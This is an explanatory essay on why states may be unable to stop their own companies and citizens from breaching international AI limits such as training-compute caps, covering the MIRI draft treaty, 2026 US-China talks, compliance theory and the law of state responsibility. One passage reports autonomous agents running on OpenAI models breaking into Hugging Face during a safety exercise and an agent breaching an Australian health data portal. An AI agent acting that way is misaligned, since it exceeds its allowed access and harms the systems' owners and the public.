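# States unable to stop their own firms and citizens from breaching international AI limits

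## What an AI limit would restrict, and who would have to obey it

An AI limit is a rule in an international agreement that restricts the training, release or use of advanced AI, such as a cap on the size of AI training. A government can keep to the cap in its own laboratories and still be in breach because a company under its jurisdiction has trained a larger model than the agreement permits. The breach is involuntary if the government tried in good faith to prevent it. No binding international limit on AI development was in force in late 2026, so no breach of this kind has been observed. The evidence comes from draft agreements and from experience with export controls on computer chips, older treaties and leaks of AI models.

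### Training, compute and weights

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called its weights. Developers set the weights by training the model rather than writing its behaviour by hand. In training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

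Compute is the processing work that training consumes, and the word also covers the hardware that does the work. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Four quantities give the total for a training run:

total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip in FLOP per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

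The H100, an AI chip from the American firm Nvidia, is often used as a yardstick and can perform up to about 990 trillion FLOP per second. Frontier models, which are among the most capable of their day, need thousands of such chips working together. The chips sit in data centres, buildings with the power, cooling and cabling to run them as one machine. Many developers own no data centre and rent time on other people's chips over the internet, so the customer, the chips and the chips' owner may be in three different countries.

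Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model with far less hardware than it took to train. If the developer posts the file for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight.

An AI limit can restrict the training run, the chips, the research that makes training cheaper, or the weights of the finished model. Proposals exist for all four kinds of limit, and each kind would bind different people.

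### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an agreement article by article. Its drafters, from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. A closely related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters say that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, that their numbers are best guesses, and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. A negotiated text would probably be milder, but theirs is worth reading closely because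 it gives figures for things that diplomats have so far left vague.

The main rules are two thresholds for training runs, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The website version adds a lower ceiling for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. The table lists these rules and how long a run of each size would take on 16 H100s and on 1,000, if the chips achieve half their top speed.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
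|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report or approval | Up to 15 days | Up to 6 hours |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring, and only with methods from an approved list | 15 days to 4 years | 6 hours to 23 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Over 4 years | Over 23 days |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP (website version) | Banned | Nearly 5 months or more | Over 2 days |

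The table includes a 16-chip column because the draft requires any linked group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to sit in a declared facility, open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues reason that anyone who stays below this size would need an impractically long time to complete a forbidden run. That is true of the main ban, which 16 chips would take four years to breach. But a small firm with 16 chips that no inspector ever visits could pass the approval threshold in about two weeks and the post-training ceiling in about five months. The website version forbids the use of small clusters for prohibited training, but the monitoring system does not cover them, so the rule relies on owners to obey or on police to catch them.

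Each party to the treaty must not conduct training above the caps itself, and must "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. That second duty covers every company, university and private person in the country. According to the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, a government must also report each mid-sized run to an international agency before it begins, and hand over all the training code. If the agency does not answer or ask for more time within 30 days, the run may go ahead. The government must also find every large cluster on its territory and move the chips into declared facilities within 120 days of the treaty taking effect.

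A party that "discovers" a training run above the thresholds, such as one by a disobedient company, must report it and halt it. The drafters evidently expect governments to sometimes learn of a violation only when the run is under way or finished. Unauthorised development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

The two versions differ on who would run the system. Scher and colleagues put a council led by the United States and China at the top, with a technical body beneath it. The website's version gives that role to an International Superintelligence Agency, whose 15-seat council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In both versions, inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, because methods for checking remotely what a chip is doing are still immature. Intelligence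 services and police would first locate the chips through supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power consumption and whistleblowers.

### Who could break each rule

The most obvious candidate to break a training cap is an AI company that wants a better model than its competitors have. It would not need to own any chips, since a customer renting 1,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in a little over three weeks. The cloud provider might know only that a paying client was keeping the machines busy. The post-training ceiling covers a wider group, because both versions of the draft class any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. A person who downloads an existing open-weight model and continues training it therefore falls under the stricter limit.

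A register of chips binds everyone who holds them, including cloud companies, universities, resellers, start-ups and smugglers. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because some owners will refuse, and because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips. They also reject the easier option of tracking only newly made chips, since those already sold could be enough to train a dangerous model.

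The draft restricts research on better training methods, so a single researcher could breach it by publishing a new idea, without using a data centre. The case for this restriction is that a cap on compute weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, which is below the approval threshold. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold by itself. If the thresholds stayed where they were, more firms and individuals would be able to build something dangerous each year without breaking a rule. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands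 of people have the skills to do research on training methods, few enough to make interviews and whistleblower schemes conceivable.

Controls on weights would apply after training. The MIRI framework concentrates on preventing dangerous models from being created, and warns that once one exists, governments would also have to control its use, by more invasive means. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A company that publishes its weights could breach such controls, and so could an employee who copies them or a thief who steals them. Some firms have built their business plans on publishing weights. Publication also has diplomatic uses, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S.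 and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

### A promise about what companies will do

Classic arms control mostly concerned things that governments owned. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, one of the precedents on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, barred each side from deploying more than 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. A president could comply by giving orders to his own armed forces.

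Frontier AI is mostly run by private companies rather than states. Scher and colleagues judge that large secret state-run AI facilities "likely don't exist today", though they expect that this may change as governments grasp what is at stake. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Their view is a judgement by treaty advocates rather than a census of the world's data centres, but it fits the public record of 2026. TAG24 reported that Anthropic, a private American developer, withheld its Mythos model from the public so that hackers could not exploit it. A control on release would regulate that kind of decision, which in this case the company made.

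Companies do not always control what they build, either. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise while running on OpenAI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Nothing in these reports suggests that the US government ordered or wanted any of this. If an agreement had forbidden such conduct, the United States would still have had to answer for it, or at least explain itself.

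Governments that sign an AI limit are largely promising that OpenAI, Anthropic, their Chinese counterparts, the cloud providers that serve them and many smaller firms will obey it. Governments can threaten, license, inspect and prosecute these firms, but they cannot comply on the firms' behalf.

### Where diplomacy stood at the end of 2026

Any serious limit on AI would need the consent of the United States and China, which discussed AI in 2026 but published no limit on its development. At their summit in Beijing in May, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Roytburg reported that the first session had just taken place when they met again in Washington in late September.

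According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China used the Washington summit to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Neither arrangement restricts what anyone may build. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

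Even this modest step depends on private companies, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems that oblige major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gave no further details about what the guardrails would contain, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. Also on 20 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI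 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. On 28 November TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had publicly explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

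The military understanding, if it holds, concerns the two governments' own forces, which each president can order to comply. But guardrails on training or releasing models would have to bind companies. Washington was already trying to control some of that activity on its own. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen talks, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. At his press briefing after the trip, Trump also announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad.

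The next occasion was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where The Standard's *US warns recent Beijing rules make China 'riskier' for firms* (2026) expected Trump and Xi to meet for the fourth time that year. Britain was to take over the G20 presidency there. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international AI safety "pact" in time for the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. But enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, said he was likely to avoid any substantive move in Miami and to begin with private talks. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He was speaking before Trump announced the guardrails, but that announcement included no terms,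 so it gives little reason to revise the forecast.

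## Involuntary breach and how it differs from deliberate cheating

Suppose the United States and China turned their announced guardrails into a binding cap on training, and an American company then broke it. China would face the same forbidden model whether the White House had ordered the training run or tried to stop it, but the causes would differ, and so would China's useful responses. Political scientists call breaking an agreement defection, and since the late 1980s they have distinguished governments that choose to defect from those that cannot avoid it.

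### Governments that cannot deliver

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described diplomacy as a game that each leader plays at two tables. The leader negotiates with foreign leaders at the international table, and at the domestic table with legislators, ministries, interest groups and anyone else whose support the leader needs to carry out a deal. Putnam called the agreements that would win this domestic support the leader's win-set. Two governments can reach a workable agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

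In this scheme, a government defects voluntarily when it breaks a promise out of self-interest because nobody can enforce it, and involuntarily when it cannot keep the promise because it lacks the necessary domestic support. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress never ratified the change.

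A government tempted to cheat may hold back if it expects to need the same partners again. This usual restraint does little about involuntary breach, because the government already wants to comply and can't. Putnam concluded that the fear of involuntary defection can be as fatal to cooperation as the fear of cheating. He wrote that a key obstacle to economic coordination among Western countries in 1985–87 was German doubt that the Reagan administration could get a budget deficit cut approved at home, however well the president meant.

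He also warned that a negotiator might pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one, and that other governments might be unable to tell. Even before signing, leaders have a reason to plead weakness, because saying "I could never get it accepted at home" is a good way to win concessions. But the plea also makes partners wonder whether the leader can deliver anything. Before the Bonn economic summit of 1978, American officials had to convince the other governments both that domestic politics limited what President Carter could promise on oil prices and that he would keep the promises he made. A negotiator who cites unruly AI companies would likewise have to show that the government can't promise more but will keep the promises it makes.

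Putnam used "ratification" broadly, to mean any domestic process needed to "endorse or implement" an agreement, with or without a formal vote. In this sense, ratification fails if labour unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. It would also fail if a country's AI companies openly refused to register their chips and the government had to give way.

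Putnam's account fits less well when a single company secretly trains an oversized model. His win-set depends on assembling enough domestic power to carry the agreement, and here the government has done that, since it has passed the law and most of the industry obeys. Putnam's distinction between will and ability still applies, but his account of coalitions explains little about the one company that breaches the cap anyway.

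In formal models of the two-level game, involuntary defection occurs only when negotiators are unsure what their domestic side will accept, because they would never propose a deal they knew it would reject. Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, found that ratification is not guaranteed when information about domestic politics is incomplete, although negotiators with domestic constraints may still expect to gain more than they would without them. Consulting domestic groups beforehand only partly solves the problem, because a group that expects its answer to influence the talks has a reason to misstate what it would accept. AI companies that hoped for a looser cap might overstate how hard a strict one would be to obey. Their government could then sign in good faith and still be wrong about which of them would comply.

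These models cover the approval of agreements, not crime, so their lesson applies only partly to lawbreaking. A government can learn before it signs who owns the large data centres and what they run, but it cannot rely on asking companies whether they intend to break the law.

### From test bans to power stations

A different line of work looks at what happens after ratification. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that governments only rarely flout a treaty on purpose. They were candid that nobody can prove this statistically, and offered it as a useful working assumption. They traced most apparent violations to three other sources:

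- **Ambiguity.** Parties can read the same words differently in good faith. A training cap would raise such disputes at once, for instance over whether a company that trains several models below the cap and then merges them has carried out one run or several.
- **Limited capacity.** A government may lack the staff, money or technical knowledge to do what it promised. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half the member states had fully met their duty to report consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help.
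- **Time.** Economic changes take years, so a snapshot can make a willing state look like a violator. Some governments would probably miss the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for chip clusters while trying to meet it.

Chayes and Chayes, writing as lawyers, treated these as defences that a state can plead when others accuse it, provided it acted in good faith.

Capacity matters most for breaches by private actors, which they illustrated by contrasting two treaties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Only states test nuclear weapons, so any government, however poor or badly organised, can comply by not testing. A treaty that requires a 30 percent cut in sulphur dioxide is also a promise between states, but power stations and cars produce the gas. The government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations, pay people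 to enforce them and hope that these measures work.

Rich countries also fail to control their own firms. The nuclear powers had agreed not to export sensitive technology to states without nuclear weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which Chayes and Chayes presumed to be among the countries most willing and able to control exports.

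The table arranges AI limits along the same line, from those most like a test ban to those that require the most policing.

| What the limit restricts | Who would have to obey | What the government would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The state's own AI laboratories and forces | Public employees and soldiers | Give orders |
| The largest training runs | Frontier developers and the cloud companies that serve them | Inspect large data centres and check what customers do there |
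| Chips | All owners, including resellers and smugglers | Trace chips already sold as well as new ones |
| Small runs and post-training | Anyone with a modest cluster and an open-weight model | Find work in places that no inspector visits |
| Weights | Developers, their staff, thieves and everyone with a copy | Prevent people from copying a file |
| Research on training methods | Thousands or tens of thousands of specialists | Watch what they publish and tell each other |

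Most of these limits are harder to keep than the sulphur treaty in one respect. The treaty's 30 percent cut applied to a country's total emissions, so a clean power station could make up for a dirty one. A ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP applies to every run, so a single company can put its country in breach even if all the others comply. The failure of export controls on Iraq is therefore the closer parallel, because a few suppliers were enough to defeat the purpose of the controls.

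Chayes and Chayes would reply that treaties seldom need perfect obedience. American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit, and the system survives as long as violations stay within acceptable bounds. How much violation is acceptable depends on what others stand to lose by relying on the rule, so the analogy is reassuring for a slightly oversized training run but much less so for the theft of a dangerous model.

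### Easy treaties and demanding ones

If most violations are honest failures, the sensible response is to clarify the rules, help weak states and make everyone's conduct visible. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is generally good but denied that this supports that response. They compared the reasoning to a school board member's after she has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She hears few mistakes at thirty concerts and decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken.

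On this view, a treaty's depth is what matters. Downs and colleagues measured depth by how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Many arms agreements were shallow. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, was easy to comply with because it left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

Downs and colleagues used a simple model of tariffs to show why deeper agreements need heavier penalties. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to equal cuts. Each gains from the agreement, but each would gain more for a while by cheating. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a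 cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

A cap like MIRI's would be very deep, since it would forbid the work on which leading companies compete. The good record of shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with it. Downs and colleagues also gave reasons to distrust some claims of incapacity. Compliance with rules issued under eleven international fisheries commissions was poor for years, and monitoring catches was expensive. But the main violators were often developed countries that could have handled the monitoring. They saw little point in restraining their own fishermen while other countries' fleets ignored the rules.

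Their evidence on oil tankers is more encouraging and directly concerns private actors. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. The International Maritime Organization then required separate ballast tanks instead. Port authorities could turn away or detain a tanker without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator some $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect. A ballast tank is easier to inspect than a discharge in mid-ocean, and the penalty fell on the shipowner. An AI agreement might gain something similar by regulating chips, which inspectors can count, although they would learn little from the count about what the chips' owners are computing.

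*Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg, 2002) found that assistance and enforcement work best together. The European Union gives member states money, extra time and guidance. When a state still fails to apply EU law, the European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and finally takes the state to the European Court of Justice. Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission opened 15,577 cases against twelve member states. About 38 percent reached the reasoned opinion and 11 percent went to court. From 1993 the court could fine states for ignoring its judgments. The Commission proposed daily fines in 21 cases between 1997 and 2000, and the court had to impose them in only one, over waste dumping in Crete.

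States received both threats and help, so the fall in numbers from stage to stage does not show how much each contributed. But evidence from other regimes supports the same conclusion. Tallberg reports that in the ozone regime, advice and assistance settled most violations, while Russia's persistent failures ended only when associated institutions threatened penalties.

The EU's record is only a partial guide to AI. Most of the cases concerned governments that were late or careless in writing EU directives into national law. An environmental law passed late still reduces pollution, but a government that catches a company after its model weights have leaked has acted too late. The EU also has an independent prosecutor and court, and private citizens can enforce its law in national courts. Tallberg thought it unlikely that other regimes would copy this arrangement, because most governments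 do not want to hand over so much power.

### Four grades of involvement

The fisheries case shows that "could not" and "would not" are too crude a pair. A government can fail to prevent a breach in at least four ways:

- **Unable:** it made a reasonable effort and could not have prevented the breach with any means within its reach.
- **Negligent:** it did not want the breach, but it neglected steps that would have prevented it.
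- **Tolerating:** it knew about the breach, or took care not to know, and chose not to use its power to stop it.
- **Directing:** it ordered, funded or carried out the breach.

A breach is clearly involuntary when the state is unable to prevent it, and clearly deliberate when the state directs it. Whether a negligent breach counts as involuntary is contested, because a government may have tried in good faith and still done less than it should. The categories in international law may not match these.

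Tallberg's test helps separate the grades. He spoke of incapacity only where the central government could not secure compliance on its own. Finland qualified in the late 1990s because the semi-autonomous Åland Islands held some of the necessary legislative powers. After Finland found an arrangement to deal with this, new EU proceedings against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999. Under this test, a government has made a choice if it keeps the final decision but calls itself unable because an interest group objects.

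Three invented cases illustrate the grades. In the first, a country licenses its large data centres and inspects them regularly. A company with forged papers rents 1,000 H100s, supposedly to search for new drugs, and spends seven weeks training a language model with about twice the permitted compute. Inspectors find out a week later, seize the weights and prosecute the directors. This government was unable to prevent the breach. But if a check it could easily have required, such as a call to the company's supposed partners, would have exposed the forgery, the government was mildly negligent.

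The second country passed a model law on the day it ratified the agreement. The law creates an inspectorate, but the government has never funded it, and it has no staff. A company trains a forbidden AI model in a well-known data centre, and ministers learn of it from a newspaper. The government is unable to stop the run that day, but it caused this inability itself. A poor country that had asked its treaty partners for help and received none would still have a fair claim to the first grade. A rich one that had rejected the inspectorate's funding request three years running would be negligent. If ministers had withheld the money because AI companies lobbied them to, they would be tolerating whatever the companies chose to do.

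Scholars would disagree about whether the rich country's breach was wilful. In a later book that Tallberg quotes, Chayes and Chayes distinguish both a lack of "priority" and a lack of capability from wilful disobedience. Under Tallberg's own test, the breach would be wilful because the government could have found the money. His view seems better for AI limits, because otherwise a state could sign an agreement, spend nothing on enforcing it and always have an excuse.

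In the third case, the security ministry hears in March that a company is training a model above the cap, but says nothing. The run ends in June, and the ministry starts using the model in July. The government tolerated this breach from March onwards, even if it knew nothing when the run began. If an official had promised the company a contract in February on condition that it went ahead, the government would have directed the breach. The company's conduct, the chips and the model would be identical in both versions. The only difference would be a private conversation, so a foreign government would have to infer which version was true.

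### Why a sincere government might refuse

Involuntary breach supplies an argument against signing that does not accuse anyone of bad faith. It runs as follows:

1. An AI limit binds private actors, and no government can guarantee that all of them will obey.
2. A single breach could seriously harm a state that has kept the limit.
3. Threats against the other government cannot remove this risk, because that government already wants to comply.
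4. A government that did want to cheat could claim that it had lost control of a company.
5. A state that stays out of the agreement avoids being held back while a rival's company moves ahead.
6. So a government that would keep its own promise, and believes that its rival would too, may still do better to refuse.

A little arithmetic shows what the argument needs. Let p be the chance that the rival's companies break the limit. Let G be what a state gains if both sides keep it, and L what the state loses if it holds back while they do not, each compared with having no agreement. Leaving everything else aside, signing pays on average if

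(1 − p) × G > p × L, which is the same as p < G ÷ (G + L).

If the loss from a breach would be nine times the gain from an agreement that holds, a state should refuse the agreement once the chance of a breach passes 10 percent. The rival's sincerity helps only to the extent that it lowers that chance.

No government can guarantee obedience, but the likelihood of a breach depends partly on how many companies are able to commit one. Suppose that twenty companies could break the cap and that each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one breach is then about 18 percent in the first year and 63 percent over five years. With three companies, it is about 3 percent in the first year. A cap on the largest training runs might involve few enough companies for governments to supervise closely, at least at first. That number would grow if governments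 had to lower the cap to keep pace with better training methods.

Whether one breach does serious harm depends on what the agreement limits. Negotiators could set a training cap well below the level they consider dangerous, so that a run somewhat above it gives nobody a decisive advantage. Security treaties have survived more serious breaches. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and Chayes and Chayes note that the United States protested for years without seriously considering withdrawal. Moscow eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. A safety margin helps less with limits on the spread of model weights, since one stolen copy of a dangerous model can be as harmful as the original.

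Threats can also work on a government that already wants to comply, by making it spend more on inspectors and stand up to its own industry. The EU's fines appear to have had this effect on national governments, while the tanker rules worked directly on private owners. Threats are useless only against a state that has already done everything it can, and such a state needs help instead.

A government that cheats deliberately can falsely claim that it lost control, as Putnam recognized. But making that claim means admitting that it cannot deliver what it promises, which weakens its position in the next negotiation and invites demands for inspectors. The excuse also becomes less believable with repeated use. These drawbacks would not stop a government that needed to cheat only once, so much depends on how well outsiders can judge intent.

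The argument is weakest in assuming that staying out offers protection. Without an agreement, the rival's companies could train the same model legally, and probably sooner. A state that signs therefore loses only the ground it gives up by restraining its own companies until it discovers the breach and responds. Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow let either side withdraw at short notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. With a similar clause and quick detection, the loss could be small for a training cap. It would be larger for a state that had given up a long technical lead, or one that had let its chips and skilled staff go. The argument is stronger for limits on weights and research, because many more people could break them and a government might not find out for years.

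## What international law holds a state responsible for

To decide whether a state is responsible for a breach, lawyers ask whether the conduct counts as the state's own and whether it falls short of what the state promised, whereas political scientists consider what the government wanted and what it could do. The standard guide to both legal questions is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a body of legal experts that reports to the UN General Assembly, which took note of the Articles in December 2001 and commended them to governments. The Articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as a statement of customary law, which binds states without their signature.

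The Articles on State Responsibility do not generally require that a state intended to do wrong. Intent and effort matter only if the treaty makes them relevant, so a government that sincerely tried to enforce an AI limit may still be responsible for a breach, depending on how negotiators worded the limit.

### Private conduct and the exceptions

Legal attribution means treating an act as a state's own under international law. The law does not attribute to a state everything its citizens and companies do, though in theory it could. The International Law Commission explained that this is partly out of respect for the autonomy of people who act on their own account. If a company trains a model above an agreed cap, the training run is the company's act, not its government's. The same presumably holds for the acts of AI agents that a company runs, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. *Treaty-Following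 AI*, a legal article on designing agents that obey treaties, proposes attributing agents' acts to the states that deploy them, but does not address privately held agents.

Article 4 attributes the conduct of every state organ to the state, including ministries, courts, armed forces and local councils. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their powers or disobey orders. In the Caire case of 1929, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that came with it. On that reasoning, a scientist who secretly used an army laboratory's chips for a forbidden run would put the state in breach, even if the defence minister had banned the project. If the same scientist rented cloud computers at home over a weekend, the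 run would be private. An inspector who took a bribe to approve a company's run would also be acting for the state.

Article 5 makes a state responsible for bodies outside its government when they exercise public powers that its law gives them. The International Law Commission gave the example of a railway company with police powers. An arrest by the company's guards is an act of the state, but its ticket sales are not. A law might similarly authorise a large cloud company to license its customers' training runs. Wrongly granting a licence would then be an act of the state, but the company's own training run would not be, even if it exceeded the limit.

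Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges and adopts that conduct clearly and unequivocally. Praise alone is not enough. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the seizure was not at first Iran's act. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) treated the continuing occupation as Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini had announced that it would continue and other Iranian authorities had supported him.

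This rule is awkward to apply to a government that learns of a forbidden training run and secretly starts using the finished model. A state can adopt conduct through its actions, without saying so, but secret use is hardly a clear acknowledgement. A state that did nothing wrong can also accept responsibility under the rule, even for conduct that it tried to prevent and deeply regrets. It might do so after a company's breach to reassure its treaty partners.

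### How much control makes a company's act the state's

Article 8 attributes private conduct to a state that instructed, directed or controlled it. Courts have disagreed about how much control attribution requires. In the 1980s the United States paid and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that this made the contras' abuses American acts. The ICJ rejected that argument in 1986, although it held the United States responsible for its own support. It ruled that even general control over a force that depended heavily on American help was not enough. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" over the operations in which the abuses took place.

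The appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test in the Tadić case of 1999. It required "overall control", meaning that a state finances and equips an armed group and also helps plan and supervise its operations. The state need not have directed the specific act. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was trying an individual and had to decide which rules of war applied, not whether a state was responsible.

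The ICJ returned to the matter in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had committed genocide through the Bosnian Serb forces that murdered more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. The court kept the effective control test for state responsibility and found that the massacre was not Serbia's act. It held that the overall control test stretched the link between a state's own conduct and its responsibility too far. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, warning that such a strict test would let states pursue criminal policies through others without answering for them directly.

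The difference would matter if an AI company that earns half its income from defence contracts, and trains on chips the defence ministry paid for, completed a run three times the cap. The money and chips alone would not make the run the state's act under either test. If officials also helped plan the company's research programme and reviewed it every month, a court using the Tadić test might attribute the run to the state, assuming that a test for armed groups carries over to companies. A court that required effective control would want evidence about this particular run. A contract specifying a model of that size, or an official's order to carry on past the cap, would probably be enough.

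Owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for the company's conduct. The International Law Commission cites a case in which a state-owned Iranian oil company seized property. A tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that the government had used its shareholding to direct the seizure. In other cases, tribunals attributed a company's conduct to the state because the state had used its ownership or control to obtain a particular result.

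### The duty to take reasonable steps

A state may be responsible for its own failure to act even when private conduct is not attributed to it. Iran, for example, was already in breach before Khomeini's announcement because it had not protected the US embassy or ended the seizure. Due diligence is the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by those under a state's jurisdiction, so a state does not breach it merely because harm occurs.

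The Corfu Channel case of 1949 shows that a government that knows of a danger in its territory must warn those at risk. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. Albania kept a close watch on the channel, and experts testified that lookouts on the coast would have seen anyone laying mines. The court added that control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but that a victim without access to the territory may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. If a government had inspectors in a data centre every day, a foreign state could use the same kind of inference to challenge a claim that nobody noticed a seven-week training run.

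Corfu Channel concerned acts that violate other states' rights. Training a large model domestically would not normally violate those rights unless an agreement forbade it, so an agreement that limits AI has to create the duty itself.

The Pulp Mills case concerned the supervision of private companies. Argentina brought it in 2006 over two mills that Uruguay had authorised on their shared river. In 2010 the ICJ said that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor public and private operators. It found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly before authorising the mills, but did not find that it had breached its duties to prevent pollution. A country that passed a model AI law but never hired an inspector would fail the due diligence standard on enforcement.

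In the Bosnian Genocide case, the court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide but had breached its duty to prevent it. The court held that a state need not succeed, but must use all means reasonably available to it from the moment it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. What this requires depends largely on the state's capacity to influence the people concerned. Serbia had close political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serb forces, and had not shown that it took any initiative to stop the killing. A government's defence contracts with a company could count against it in the same way. They might not make the company's training run an act of the state, but they would give the government influence that it had to use.

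Serbia also could not have escaped responsibility by proving that its efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. The court was discussing genocide and said that it was not setting a general rule for every duty to prevent. Negotiators who wanted the same standard in an AI agreement would be wise to write it in.

### One training cap, drafted two ways

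A duty of result requires a state to bring about a particular outcome. A duty of conduct requires it to make a proper effort. The International Law Commission left the choice to the authors of each treaty, because whether a breach exists depends on the precise terms of the obligation. A cap on training could take either form:

- **Result:** "No training run above 10^24 FLOP shall take place within a Party's jurisdiction. A Party is responsible for any such run, whatever steps it took to prevent it."
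- **Conduct:** "Each Party shall take all reasonable measures to prevent training runs above 10^24 FLOP within its jurisdiction."

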